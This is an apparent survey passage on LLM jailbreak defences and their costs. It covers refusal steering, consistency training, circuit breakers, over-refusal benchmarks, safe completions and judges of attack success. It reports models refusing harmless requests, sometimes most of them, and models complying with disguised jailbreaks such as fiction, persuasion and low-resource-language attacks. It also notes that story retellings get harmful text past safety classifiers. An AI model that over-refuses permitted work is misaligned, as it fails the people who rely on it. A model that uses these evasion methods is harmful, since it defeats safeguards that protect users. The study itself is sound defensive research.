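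Steering towards refusal doesn't always make the writing worse. In *The Geometry of Refusal*, Ratnakar and Vats (2026) steered Qwen-2.5-7B mildly towards refusal by adjusting the scores of output tokens rather than the activations. The coherence of its replies, as scored by a judge model, rose from 3.84 to 4.14 out of 5. The prompts were harmful requests, so part of the rise may come from clean, short refusals, which are easy to write well, replacing hedged, half-compliant answers. The result therefore doesn't show how the same steering would affect a long answer to a harmless question.

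### Steering only some prompts

The last row of the Phi-3 Mini table shows the results of steering only when a separate classifier labels the prompt unsafe. This kept most of the added refusals of unsafe prompts and removed nearly all of the damage. Refusal of safe prompts rose only from 6.0% to 9.1%, and MMLU fell by less than three points.

The classifier and the test set behind the refusal figures both came from the WildGuard team, so the classifier was tested on familiar kinds of prompts, which favoured the method. When it missed an unsafe prompt, the model had no extra protection, which is why refusal of unsafe prompts rose no higher than 85.9%. O'Brien and colleagues expect jailbreaks that fool such classifiers to get past conditional steering too. They also tested the method only on single messages. In a conversation that escalates gradually, each message might pass as harmless, and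 the steering would never switch on unless the classifier read the whole history.

Conditional steering moves much of the problem from the chat model to the classifier. This is still useful because a developer can replace or retrain the classifier without changing the model. But the side effects in the table are small only if the classifier correctly recognizes harmless prompts, and a stricter classifier that caught more attacks would probably also trigger steering on more harmless prompts.

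### Steering away from refusal

Developers also steer in the other direction, to reduce over-refusal. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) tested five ways of doing this on four open-weight models with up to eight billion parameters. They checked whether each model became more willing to answer harmless requests, stayed fluent and accurate, and still refused harmful requests, both with and without a jailbreak.

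Most of the methods did well on the first three checks. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 84% of the harmless but alarming requests before steering, and steering raised that by 4 to 10 percentage points. Steering did not significantly change the model's fluency or its accuracy on MMLU and GSM8K. Before steering, the model responded safely to 97% of direct harmful requests. Four methods kept that rate within four percentage points, and the fifth lowered it by ten points.

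With jailbreaks added, the same model's safe-response rate fell from 55% to between 25% and 36%. In relative terms it lost between 35% and 55% of its robustness. The other three models also became less robust, by amounts between 5 and 18 percentage points. (The best of the Llama models to begin with, a three-billion-parameter version that was safe on 92% of the jailbreaks, lost between 8 and 15 points.)

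Goyal and Daumé tuned these methods with safety in mind, but without jailbreak prompts. They included refusals of harmful requests among the examples that set the steering direction, and they chose the strength that best separated compliance on harmless requests from compliance on harmful ones. One of the five methods even removes from its steering direction the part that overlaps with genuine refusal, yet it lowered the Llama model's score by 25 points.

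Goyal and Daumé explain that disguising a harmful request moves it closer to harmless ones inside the model. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, jailbreak prompts produced activations much closer to those for harmless requests than their undisguised versions did. A push towards compliance in that region therefore also makes the model more compliant with jailbreaks. This fits *HARC*'s finding that jailbreaks suppress the signals for harm and refusal before the model writes anything. Tuning on jailbreak prompts might help, but Goyal and Daumé doubt that the benefit would carry over to new kinds of attack.

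Steering a model for a purpose unrelated to refusal can also make it easier to jailbreak. Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, steered three models from 2023 and 2024 towards writing JSON, a format that programs can read. The share of valid JSON rose from 61% to 74% in Llama-2-7B-Chat, with smaller gains in the others. They also steered the models towards general compliance, which cut Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusals of harmless requests from 2% to zero. Both kinds of steering made the models more vulnerable to jailbreaks, and in some cases automated attacks succeeded nearly 99% of the time.

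Xiong and colleagues attribute much of this to the opening tokens. A reply that has to start as JSON can't start with an apology, and Qi and colleagues had already shown that much of a model's refusal depends on those first few words. The trade-off looks particularly poor for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had almost no over-refusal to reduce.

### Consistency training

Consistency training changes a model's weights instead of its activations, teaching it to answer a disguised request as it would answer the plain one. "Consistency" here means agreement between the replies to those two prompts, not agreement with earlier turns of a conversation. The model already refuses the plain request, so its own refusals serve as training examples and nobody has to write them.

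In the older version, the original model answers the plain request x once, and training then makes that answer y more probable after the disguised request x̃, by minimising

L = −Σ log P(y | x̃)

over all the disguised versions. Another version leaves the reply alone and trains the model's internal activations on the disguised prompt to match those on the plain one. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) compares the two. Training on replies gave the stronger defence against jailbreaks, while training on activations had almost no effect on refusals of harmless requests. So the better defence was also the one more likely to cost something.

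Han and colleagues argue that the older version goes wrong because the model learns to copy fixed answers. In their method, the model in training (the student) writes its own reply to the disguised request. A frozen copy of the original model (the teacher) sees only the plain request and scores the student's reply token by token:

δₜ = log P_student(yₜ | x̃, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − log P_teacher(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

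Where δₜ is large, the student has generated a token to which the teacher assigns a low probability, and training makes that token less likely. The student then generates new replies, so the training data continues to reflect its current behaviour.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b on 100 harmful requests with disguised versions, and tested them on 100 others. Before this training, prewritten jailbreaks succeeded 32–38% of the time. Both versions of consistency training reduced this to 0–4%, so this test showed little difference between them.

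In a harder test, Han and colleagues trained a separate attacking model against each defended model. These attackers succeeded on an average of 97% of requests against undefended models. Against the older version of consistency training, they succeeded on about 12% for Qwen3-4B and 4% for Qwen3-8B, and against the new version, on 0% and 1%. The paper's figures for the older version conflict. According to the abstract, it blocks 87% of attacks on average, which implies a 13% success rate, but the results section gives an average of 5%. The new version blocks nearly all attacks in both sections, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

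The two versions of the training differ more clearly in how much they harm the model's usefulness. After jailbreak training with the older version, gpt-oss-20b fell to single-digit accuracy on tests of science, mathematics and instruction-following. It also refused many more harmless requests than it did after the new training. A model in that state resists attacks partly because it handles ordinary requests badly or refuses them. The new version preserved what Han and colleagues call "substantial capability", and across their experiments it matched or beat the older one on these tests, allowing for sampling error. None of the tests measures conversational quality, so they don't show whether the model stays as coherent in long conversations as it was before.

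The method also assumes that the disguise never changes the right answer. In one of the paper's examples, the plain request is for a scam script and the disguised one is for a film scene in which a fraudster deceives a victim. The newly trained model refuses to write the scene. Whether that is a success depends on how useful the dialogue would be in a real scam, and screenwriters do ask for such scenes. Fiction is sometimes the whole purpose of a request, but training on pairs like this one teaches the model to disregard the fictional framing.

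Flaws in the original model are also a problem. As Han and colleagues acknowledge, the training can only teach a model to respond the way the original did to the plain request. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites work by Africa and Mani in which consistency training made existing forms of misalignment worse. If the original model's refusals are shallow in Qi and colleagues' sense, the trained model might learn to open with a refusal without learning to stop partway through a harmful answer.

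### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers are meant for exactly that case, in which harmful text is already under way. Zou, Phan and colleagues introduced them in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024). Instead of teaching the model which words to write, they train it so that the internal activity behind harmful text no longer works as it did. In outline, the training minimises

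L = a · max(0, cos(h_new, h_old)) on harmful text + b · ‖h_new − h_old‖ on harmless text

where h_old and h_new are the model's activations before and after training, and a and b set the balance. The cosine term pushes activity on harmful text away from its old direction until the two are at least perpendicular. The other term holds activity on harmless text where it was.

Since the method acts on the model's internal representations, it doesn't depend on recognising a particular disguise or on the reply starting with a refusal. It should therefore work in the middle of a sentence or late in a conversation, where the other defences in this section have had little testing. The drawback is that the harmful-text term contains no target reply, so it doesn't train the model to produce a refusal, an explanation or even a grammatical sentence. The model may refuse, but it may also break off or produce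 repetition and fragments.

If the request was harmful, broken text does no damage, and some developers may be happy with it. But it is still a poor reply because the user gets no explanation, and someone whose harmless request triggered the mechanism can't tell whether the broken text is a safety measure or a fault. The cosine term would not help a developer who wanted safe completions.

Broken text also complicates the measurements, because a low ASR can result from either broken text or refusal. The score that Wang and colleagues used for steering would distinguish the two. To find out how much a defence worsens responses for ordinary users, a researcher would also need to check the coherence of responses to harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, since these are the harmless requests that the trained model is most likely to treat as harmful.

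### Utility loss across defences

Each of these studies uses its own models and tests, so the defences' drawbacks are hard to compare. In *You Can't Eat Your Cake and Have It Too* (2025), Mai, Hong and colleagues ran the same three tests on seven defences, using seven models from before 2025. The defences did not include circuit breakers or activation steering. The researchers measured accuracy on 570 multiple-choice questions, ASR under six jailbreak methods, and the false-refusal rate on 500 requests that look more harmful than they are. The table shows a selection of the results, with ASR averaged over the six methods. The safety reminder is text added to each prompt, while the other two defences involve fine-tuning.

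| Model and defence | Accuracy | Average ASR | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, none | 77% | 34% | 9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, safety reminder | 82% | 11% | 22% |
| Llama 3, none | 66% | 2% | 19% |
| Llama 3, safety reminder | 64% | 1% | 76% |
| Llama 3, safety-preference training | 62% | 3% | 95% |
| Vicuna, none | 48% | 56% | 11% |
| Vicuna, safety reminder | 48% | 36% | 38% |
| Vicuna, unlearning harmful knowledge | 49% | 4% | 40% |
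| Mistral v0.2, none | 18% | 66% | 7% |
| Mistral v0.2, unlearning harmful knowledge | 50% | 10% | 42% |

The same reminder was a fair bargain for GPT-4 Turbo and a terrible one for Llama 3. Llama 3 resisted nearly all of the attacks without help, so the reminder had almost nothing to gain and quadrupled the false refusals. Accuracy hardly registers any of this, falling by only two points. (Half of the 500 requests carried the label "controversial", so some of those refusals are more defensible than the column heading suggests.)

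Mistral's gain in accuracy is also misleading, because Mai and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it didn't follow the requested format, and the undefended Mistral's answers often didn't. Fine-tuning trained the model to follow the format, which made its answers more useful to a program reading them but didn't add to its knowledge.

Another defence puts an example of a refused harmful request before the user's prompt. This raised Llama 2's false-refusal rate from 46% to 91% and lowered its accuracy from 31% to 3%. Mai and colleagues read the refusals and found that the model was often fluently refusing the example instead of the user's request. A filter that blocks prompts with high perplexity caused no false refusals but stopped none of the attacks, because the jailbreaks were ordinary readable text.

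Mai and colleagues combine the three results into one index, the cube root of accuracy × (1 − ASR) × (1 − false-refusal rate). Unlearning harmful knowledge scores highest at 0.65, just above no defence at 0.63, and safety-preference training scores lowest at 0.31. But these scores come from averages over different models. The researchers tested unlearning only on Vicuna and Mistral v0.2, whose index without a defence works out at 0.49, so unlearning raised it by about 0.16 rather than 0.02. They tested safety-preference training only on Llama 3, which scores about 0.81 undefended, so the training lowered its index by about 0.50 rather than 0.32.

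## Flat refusal, partial help and refusing harmless requests

Defences against jailbreaks often make a model refuse more harmless requests, as steering and safety reminders did. A developer can try to avoid this by training the model to judge requests by the likely consequences of an answer, or to give partial help where it would have refused. Both approaches have made models more helpful in tests. But a model that gives partial help can misjudge how much it can safely tell the user.

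### Measuring over-refusal

To measure over-refusal, researchers collect harmless prompts that look harmful and count how many a model refuses. XSTest, an early benchmark, uses harmless requests that contain alarming words. *OR-Bench* (2024) is much larger, with 80,000 prompts and a harder subset of 1,000. It also includes 600 toxic prompts, because a model that answered everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

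In one test, recent models seldom refused ordinary technical work. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) gave nine models questions about laboratory protocols. Gemini 3.6 Flash refused 106 of 1,490 requests (7.1%), while the other eight, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, refused none. Every refusal scored zero, which lowered Gemini's score on a test of laboratory skill. The test isn't meant to measure over-refusal, and prompts chosen because they look alarming would probably have produced more refusals.

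### Risky words and risky consequences

Wu, Quan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Read the Scene, Not the Script* that jailbreaks and over-refusals have the same cause. They say safety training teaches models to react to how a request sounds and to pay too little attention to what would happen if someone acted on the answer. A request can sound harmful or harmless, and acting on the answer can be harmful or harmless, which gives four combinations.

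| | A full answer would do harm | A full answer would do no harm |
|---|---|---|
| Sounds risky | "Help me deceive people with fake reviews of my bakery." | "How do I kill a Python process?" |
| Sounds harmless | "For a marketing exercise, write ten reviews from named customers, ready to post." | "How long should rye dough rise?" |

A model that goes by wording alone will correctly refuse to help deceive people and correctly answer the question about dough. But it will also write the ten reviews, which is a successful jailbreak, and refuse to explain how to close a computer program, which is an over-refusal. (The Python question is an example from Wu and colleagues.)

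To test models on all four combinations, they drafted 150 sets of four requests with GPT-4o and checked them by hand. Each request has a background sentence that controls how risky it sounds and a question that controls how risky the answer would be. They then used GPT-4o to judge the replies of 12 open-weight models. The table shows six of these models.

| Model | Harmful requests that sound harmless: answered | Harmless requests that sound risky: refused |
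|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 16.8% | 46.2% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 17.9% | 64.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 18.1% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-30B, ordinary version | 20.3% | 38.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 68.6% | 18.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 83.8% | 8.7% |

Models that resisted the disguised requests better also refused more harmless ones. Across all 12 models, the rank correlation between the two is about 0.90, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Most of this correlation comes from the gap between a cautious group and a permissive one. Six models answered fewer than 22% of the disguised requests but refused between 38% and 65% of the harmless ones, so a model can match another's resistance with far fewer needless refusals.

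Wu and colleagues also conclude that training a model to reason makes over-refusal worse. That is true of the two Qwen3 versions, but the DeepSeek reasoning models refused fewer than 10% of the harmless requests.

The correlation alone doesn't show that wording is the cause. Any model that judges harm imperfectly will help with some harmful requests and refuse some harmless ones, and making it more cautious will reduce the first mistake but increase the second. Stronger evidence would come from directing a model's attention to consequences and seeing whether both mistakes become rarer.

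Wu and colleagues first tested the effect of instructions on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. With no special instruction, the model complied with 72.8% of persuasion jailbreaks and answered 65.6% of the harmless requests in XSTest. When told to attend to safety, it complied with 35.0% of the jailbreaks and answered 45.7% of the harmless requests. When told to attend to consequences, it complied with 27.0% and answered 50.0%. The consequences instruction therefore worked better than the safety instruction on both measures, but it still made the model refuse more harmless requests than it did with no special instruction.

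Fine-tuning did better. After training on 4,000 examples of reasoning about consequences, the same model complied with 35.3% of the persuasion jailbreaks and answered 70.6% of XSTest, so it made fewer mistakes of both kinds, complying with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. However, training on safety answers with no written reasoning gave similar results, 37.3% and 68.7%, so it is unclear how much the consequence reasoning contributed. Mistral-7B became much safer but refused slightly more harmless requests.

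Zhao and colleagues found that models can answer requests they have classified as harmful and refuse ones they have classified as harmless, so reliance on wording probably doesn't fully explain either failure. Better judgement of consequences would not necessarily correct them.

### Training for safe completions

OpenAI's safe-completion training matters most for dual-use requests, whose answers have both legitimate and harmful uses. A question about how car thieves operate might come from a worried owner or from a thief. Yes-or-no training allows only a full answer or a refusal. OpenAI's newer policy permits a broad overview of commonly known methods but not practical instructions.

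The reward r = h · s, the product of helpfulness and safety, is highest for the overview. Suppose detailed instructions score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a curt refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and the overview scores 0.7 and 1. The rewards are then 0, 0.1 and 0.7.

Before this stage, fine-tuning teaches the model to choose between a direct answer, a safe completion and a refusal that gives a brief reason and suggests alternatives. The policy also has graders judge whether the reply would make harmful action materially easier, instead of whether the user is seeking advice on wrongdoing. If a user states a clear intention to do harm, the model should refuse to give even information that would otherwise be allowed.

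Yuan and colleagues use OpenAI's o3 to show how yes-or-no training can fail. The model, which had that training, fully answered a technical question worded neutrally but refused a request for the same information when the wording was slightly more suspicious. Wu and colleagues describe the same dependence on surface cues.

Yuan and colleagues isolated the effect of the new method by training two models that differed only in their safety training. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four replies to each. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts and about equally safe on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. Its safe replies to malicious prompts also scored over one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Part of that gain comes from the scale itself, on which a flat refusal gets the lowest mark and any reply with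 safety advice gets at least one point more.

They also compared GPT-5 Thinking with o3 and found GPT-5 safer by nine percentage points on dual-use prompts and by ten on malicious ones, though the two models differ in many ways besides their safety training. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

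Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy gave similar verdicts on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. In the controlled comparison, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies and 87% of the refusal-trained model's replies as safe. They found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model's reply more helpful 30%.

### What OpenAI now asks of its models

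In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm now means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. A new subsection explains how models should use earlier conversation and other context to understand what a person wants.

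This puts more weight on judgement than an earlier version of the Model Spec did. OpenAI's *sharing the latest model spec* presented that version as a complete account of why its models should refuse. But the practical change may be small. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice. He also objected that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they give little guidance on difficult cases.

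### When the user explains

Users often explain what a request is for only after the model first refuses. Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models then become more useful in *Useless but Safe?*. They gave each of 398 harmful-sounding requests a harmless purpose, adapted from contexts that human annotators had validated. One simulated user asks how to impersonate a public figure on social media and later explains that the question is for a marketing course.

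The researchers planned the user's side of each conversation as a sequence of moves. Three kinds of move clarify the purpose:

- explaining the purpose without asking again
- asking again with the purpose made clear
- moving to a related question that serves the same purpose

The other moves add no such information. The user may object to the refusal, reword the request, hesitate ("Hmm, let me think") or acknowledge the reply ("I see, okay"). Gemini 3 Flash turned each planned move into a message that fitted the conversation so far. In a sample of these messages, a majority of human annotators judged 82.1% natural.

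The plans produced 5,970 conversations of four to twelve messages, counting both speakers. Two thirds included at least one clarification. Zheng and colleagues ran the conversations with 14 models.

For each request, they also made a checklist of information that would serve the harmless purpose, with 18 items on average. They drew the items from the answers of five capable models and removed any that might help someone do harm. If C is the checklist, the usefulness of a conversation is

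U = (number of items in C that at least one reply provides) / (number of items in C)

Gemini 2.5 Flash checked each reply against each item, and GPT-5.2 scored each reply from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. A conversation's score is the highest score among its replies, and 4 or more counts as harmful. The table gives results for six of the models.

| Model | Useful, first reply | Useful, purpose stated at the start | Useful, with clarifications | Useful, without clarifications | Harmful, first reply | Harmful, with clarifications |
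|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10.5% | 25.2% | 52.5% | 15.3% | 5.6% | 28.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.2% | 45.9% | 49.9% | 28.5% | 7.9% | 12.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% | 52.1% | 57.4% | 31.4% | 18.1% | 51.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 29.6% | 67.6% | 66.3% | 44.1% | 24.9% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 30.6% | 70.7% | 75.2% | 49.6% | 9.4% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.4% | 63.2% | 65.4% | 42.8% | 4.3% | 22.4% |

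Across the 14 models, the first reply covered 10.5% to 37.6% of the checklist, and the whole conversation with clarifications covered 37.0% to 75.2%. Every model except DeepSeek-V3.1 covered more in these conversations than in a single reply to a prompt that stated the purpose at the start. The conversations had an advantage in that comparison because they allowed up to six replies. But the extra replies can't explain most of the increase, because coverage rose by only 5 to 20 percentage points in conversations without clarifications, compared with 24 to 51 in those with them.

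Explaining the purpose was the most efficient move, raising the usefulness of a reply by 16.4 percentage points relative to the model's average and its harmfulness by 0.32. Asking again while making the purpose clear raised usefulness by 14.9 points but harmfulness by 0.84. Objections and rewordings lowered usefulness by 7.1 points without making the reply safer. Hesitations and acknowledgements lowered it by about 15 points. Zheng and colleagues interpret this as suspicion of users who pause, but a simpler explanation is that messages like "I see, okay" contain nothing for the model to answer.

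### Why the first refusal gave no lasting advantage

Zheng and colleagues then grouped the conversations by how useful the first reply had been. Some began with a refusal that covered nothing on the checklist, some with partial help and some with a fairly full answer. When the user clarified the purpose of the request, all three groups ended with average harmfulness scores between 3.0 and 3.3, so models that had first refused ended up giving replies about as harmful as those from models that had helped from the start. The flat refusals delayed the useful information, and without clarifications those conversations stayed largely unhelpful.

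In a regression on the same conversations, the safety of the first reply did predict the safety of the conversation. After allowing for conversation length and the number of clarifications, each extra point of harmfulness in the first reply went with 0.56 extra points for the conversation. This is compatible with the group result because the groups reflect how useful the first reply was, while the regression uses how harmful it was, and a less useful reply is not always a safer one. Part of the 0.56 is automatic, since a conversation's score is that of its worst reply, which can never be lower than the score of the first.

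The increase in harmful conversations also varied greatly between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-Next-80B gave harmful first replies at similar rates, 7.9% and 9.4%. With clarifications, the rates rose to 12.2% and 65.0%. Haiku covered less of the checklist but still more than doubled its initial usefulness.

Every simulated user in this test was honest and meant no harm, but the harmful replies they received still matter because a model can't verify an explanation. Someone with a harmful aim could also mention a marketing course and receive the same replies. A model that updates readily on a stated purpose may be easier to persuade with a false one.

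### Refusals in conversations with children

For some users, how a model refuses matters as much as whether it does. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) presents a benchmark of questions that children aged 7 to 11 might ask. A judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored replies from 1 to 5 on content safety and on qualities such as emotional support, age-appropriateness and guidance towards a trusted adult. A flat refusal can score high on content safety but low on the other qualities.

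When the prompt gave no sign that the user was a child, 25.1% of the replies from 13 models contained a refusal without adequate guidance. For questions about self-harm, the figure was 83.8%.

In longer conversations, where Gemma-4-31B played the child and asked five questions in a row, the quality of the replies tended to fall. For the most affected model and setting, the average drop from the first reply to the worst later one was 0.959 points. Arif and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to more generic refusals and less emotional support, particularly in Llama models, rather than to a general increase in harmful content. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite were more stable. Telling the models the child's age raised their scores but did not significantly slow the decline.

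This is the opposite of what usually happens under adversarial persistence, where models that first refuse later comply. Some of the children's follow-up questions pushed towards answers unsuitable for their age, so a later refusal may have been the right decision, badly delivered. Real children might also behave differently from the simulated ones, and the researchers did not calibrate the judge's scores against those of human experts.

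### How users react to refusals

Adults also dislike flat refusals. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, 480 people in the United States each took on a series of harmless or malicious purposes and rated prewritten replies, giving 3,840 ratings. Compared with full compliance, flat refusals lowered satisfaction, perceived helpfulness and willingness to use the model again the most. Partial compliance lowered them less than half as much, and explained refusals and redirections to a safer topic fell in between.

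These preferences are a poor guide to safety. Participants preferred full compliance even when their assigned purpose was malicious, and that purpose had little effect on their ratings. The partially compliant responses they rated also hid that something was missing. Participants liked redirection less, although it is closer to a safe completion because it openly declines before offering something else. Partial compliance may therefore have appealed to them partly because it hid the refusal, and a developer who values honesty would not want to copy that.

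The study also tested six reward models, which score replies during training. They often ranked partial compliance last among the ways of refusing, and several gave flat refusals the top score when the purpose was malicious. This may be one reason the nine chat models in the study seldom used partial compliance.

### The case for flat refusal

A flat refusal reveals nothing harmful, whoever is asking. A partial answer is safe only if the model withholds the right details, and the model may misjudge what the user already knows or could work out. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that an emphasis on helpfulness can lead a model to reveal unsafe detail. In their controlled comparison, safe-completion training made the model slightly less safe on malicious requests about illicit behaviour, though they judge most of the extra failures to be minor.

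The reward can still favour an answer that includes some harmful detail. If the overview of car theft earns 0.7, a version with one harmful detail added might score 0.95 for helpfulness and 0.8 for safety. Its reward would be 0.76, so training would favour it over the fully safe version. A stricter safety score would prevent this, but only if the grader could reliably spot the harmful detail.

Several partial answers might each stay within the policy but together give a user what the policy was meant to withhold. The harmfulness score in *Useless but Safe?* would miss this because it reflects only the worst single reply.

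Flat refusals are easier to audit than partial answers. A reviewer can compare refusals with a list of forbidden topics, but checking a partial answer about biology may take a biologist. Users can also learn a fixed rule, and an explicit refusal at least makes clear that they need to look elsewhere.

Models do not always apply even a simple rule against a topic predictably. For example, o3 answered or refused the same technical question depending on its wording. Developers can keep some of the clarity of a refusal without its bluntness. *ALTSTEER* (2026), a steering method, aims to leave the decision to refuse unchanged and add an explanation and constructive alternatives. A reviewer could still check the decision separately, but would also have to check the alternatives for leaked harmful information.

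## How a reply is judged safe or unsafe

A jailbreak study can produce thousands of replies, so researchers label most of them with an automatic judge, which may be a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier or a language model given written criteria. Labels can differ so much between judges that the same attack ranks first under one and last under another. Much of the difference comes from replies that neither refuse nor help.

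### Matching refusal phrases

The simplest judge searches the reply for stock refusal phrases, such as an apology, and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. It ignores the request, so an unrelated paragraph about rye bread, incoherent text and a full set of harmful instructions all count as successes. The striking early results for SafeLoRA came from this kind of judge.

Phrase matching also makes the opposite mistake of judging a harmful reply safe, because the reply can contain a listed phrase. *HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested nearly 20 judges and found that the word "illegal", which phrase lists treat as a sign of refusal, appeared in 15.33% of harmful replies.

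One benchmark counts a reply as harmful only if it is unsafe, relevant to the request and useful for carrying it out. Each harmful request comes with four harmful replies and eight harmless ones. Three of the harmless replies are safe, three answer some other harmful request, one repeats the request, and one promises to help but adds nothing. A judge gets full marks on a request only if it scores every harmful reply above every harmless one. On a scale from 0 to 1, no phrase list scored above 0.005. The best classifier scored 0.613, and the best language model with written criteria scored 0.750.

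ROUGE, an older formula that counts how many words of a reference answer also appear in the reply, scored highest, at 0.823. The benchmark's design probably helped, since its irrelevant replies were reference answers to other requests and would share few words with the right reference answer. ROUGE needs a harmful reference answer for every request, which limits its use.

### Trained classifiers

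A trained classifier is a model that has learned from labelled examples to recognise harmful text. It usually takes the request and the reply as input and returns a label or a score. It can detect harm even when the wording is not on any phrase list, but it becomes unreliable when replies differ from its training examples, as Llama Guard did with one-letter replies from fine-tuned models.

Yang and colleagues found that classifiers often labelled irrelevant replies and repeated requests as harmful. They suggest that many classifiers never learned to account for relevance or usefulness. Some classifiers also missed harmful content when the reply presented it as a cautionary example. Llama Guard gave such replies an average score of 0.082 out of 1, close to its scores for safe replies.

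A change of style alone can make a classifier miss harmful replies. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) took 100 replies, half of them harmful, and had a language model retell each one as a story. Human labels for the retold replies matched the original labels, but the share of harmful replies missed rose from 12% to 36% for the HarmBench classifier and from 50% to 70% for ShieldGemma. These increases amount to only 12 and 10 replies, so their exact sizes are uncertain. Llama Guard 3 missed no more than before. A classifier with this weakness would make role-play and fiction look less effective as attacks than they are.

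### A language model with written criteria

The third method gives a general language model the request, the reply and a set of instructions for scoring. A widely used set comes from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. The judge model decides whether the reply refuses, then rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. The score is

z = (1 − r)(s + c − 2)/8

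where r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, s is the rating for specificity and c the rating for convincingness. Subtracting 2 and dividing by 8 puts the average of the two ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. The request for a fake bakery review could produce these scores:

| Reply | r | s | c | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model declines to write the review | 1 | any | any | 0 |
| The model agrees to help and writes nothing more | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
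| The model writes a detailed review that sounds only partly genuine | 0 | 4 | 3 | 0.625 |

Refusals and empty replies both score zero, which makes sense for measuring what an attacker gains. But a developer also needs r, because z alone doesn't show whether the model refused or broke down. The ratings also don't require the reply to be correct, so a confident, detailed answer that would never work can score close to 1.

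Souly and colleagues checked their judge against human labels for 1,361 replies, taking the median of five people's ratings for each. The replies came from 17 jailbreak methods and four models. The table gives some of the results on a scale from 0 to 1. A positive bias means the judge overrated the attacks. The last column shows how well the judge's ranking of jailbreak methods against GPT-3.5 Turbo matched the human ranking, where 1 is a perfect match.

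| Judge | Bias | Average error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | +0.484 | 0.580 | −0.394 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.013 | 0.090 | 0.819 |
| GPT-4 with an earlier set of criteria | +0.208 | 0.262 | 0.157 |
| StrongREJECT criteria | +0.012 | 0.077 | 0.846 |

Phrase matching ranked some of the attacks in reverse order. The two sets of written criteria also gave very different results, so using a language model as the judge doesn't guarantee accuracy. The earlier set is the 1-to-5 harm scale that Qi, Zeng and colleagues used on their fine-tuned models. StrongREJECT's average error was small partly because many replies were clearly harmless. On replies that people rated at least partly harmful, its error was 0.196.

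A judge model can make mistakes even with clear criteria. Yang and colleagues tested GPT-4o with the JailbreakBench criteria, under which a judge should label a reply safe if it agrees to help but gives no harmful content. GPT-4o still gave such replies an average harm score of 0.961 out of 1. Like the chat models it judges, it seems to give too much weight to a compliant opening.

### Three judges on the same attacks

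Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, compared all three kinds of judge. They ran eight attacks on three open-weight models, Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, using 50 harmful requests from AdvBench. Their classifier was trained on pairs of replies in which people preferred one for its helpfulness and harmlessness. For the judge that used written criteria, they gave Qwen3-30B the StrongREJECT instructions and counted a score above 0.5 as a successful attack. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) averaged over the three models.

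| Attack | Refusal phrases | Classifier | Written criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Fiction | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |
| No attack | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Low-resource languages are those with relatively little text for a model to learn from, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Attacks that used them ranked first when replies were judged by phrase matching or by a classifier, but last when replies were judged by written criteria, where they did worse than asking plainly.

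To find out why, Nguyen and colleagues reviewed the 50 Vicuna replies that went to the classifier. In 31 of them, the model had only translated the request back into English. The classifier had counted 40 of the 50 as successes, so at least 21 of those successes must have been translations. A translation can be fluent, and it contains all the alarming words of the request, but it gives the user no new information.

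The classifier did not always give higher success rates than the written criteria. For the fiction attack, it found no successes on any model, while the rate under the written criteria was 37.3%. The classifier may have missed harm inside a story, as some of the classifiers in *Know Thy Judge* did. Phrase matching did not always give the highest rate either. For persuasion on Vicuna, its rate was 92%, compared with 100% under the written criteria, presumably because some harmful replies contained a listed phrase. No fixed correction could therefore convert one judge's rates into another's.

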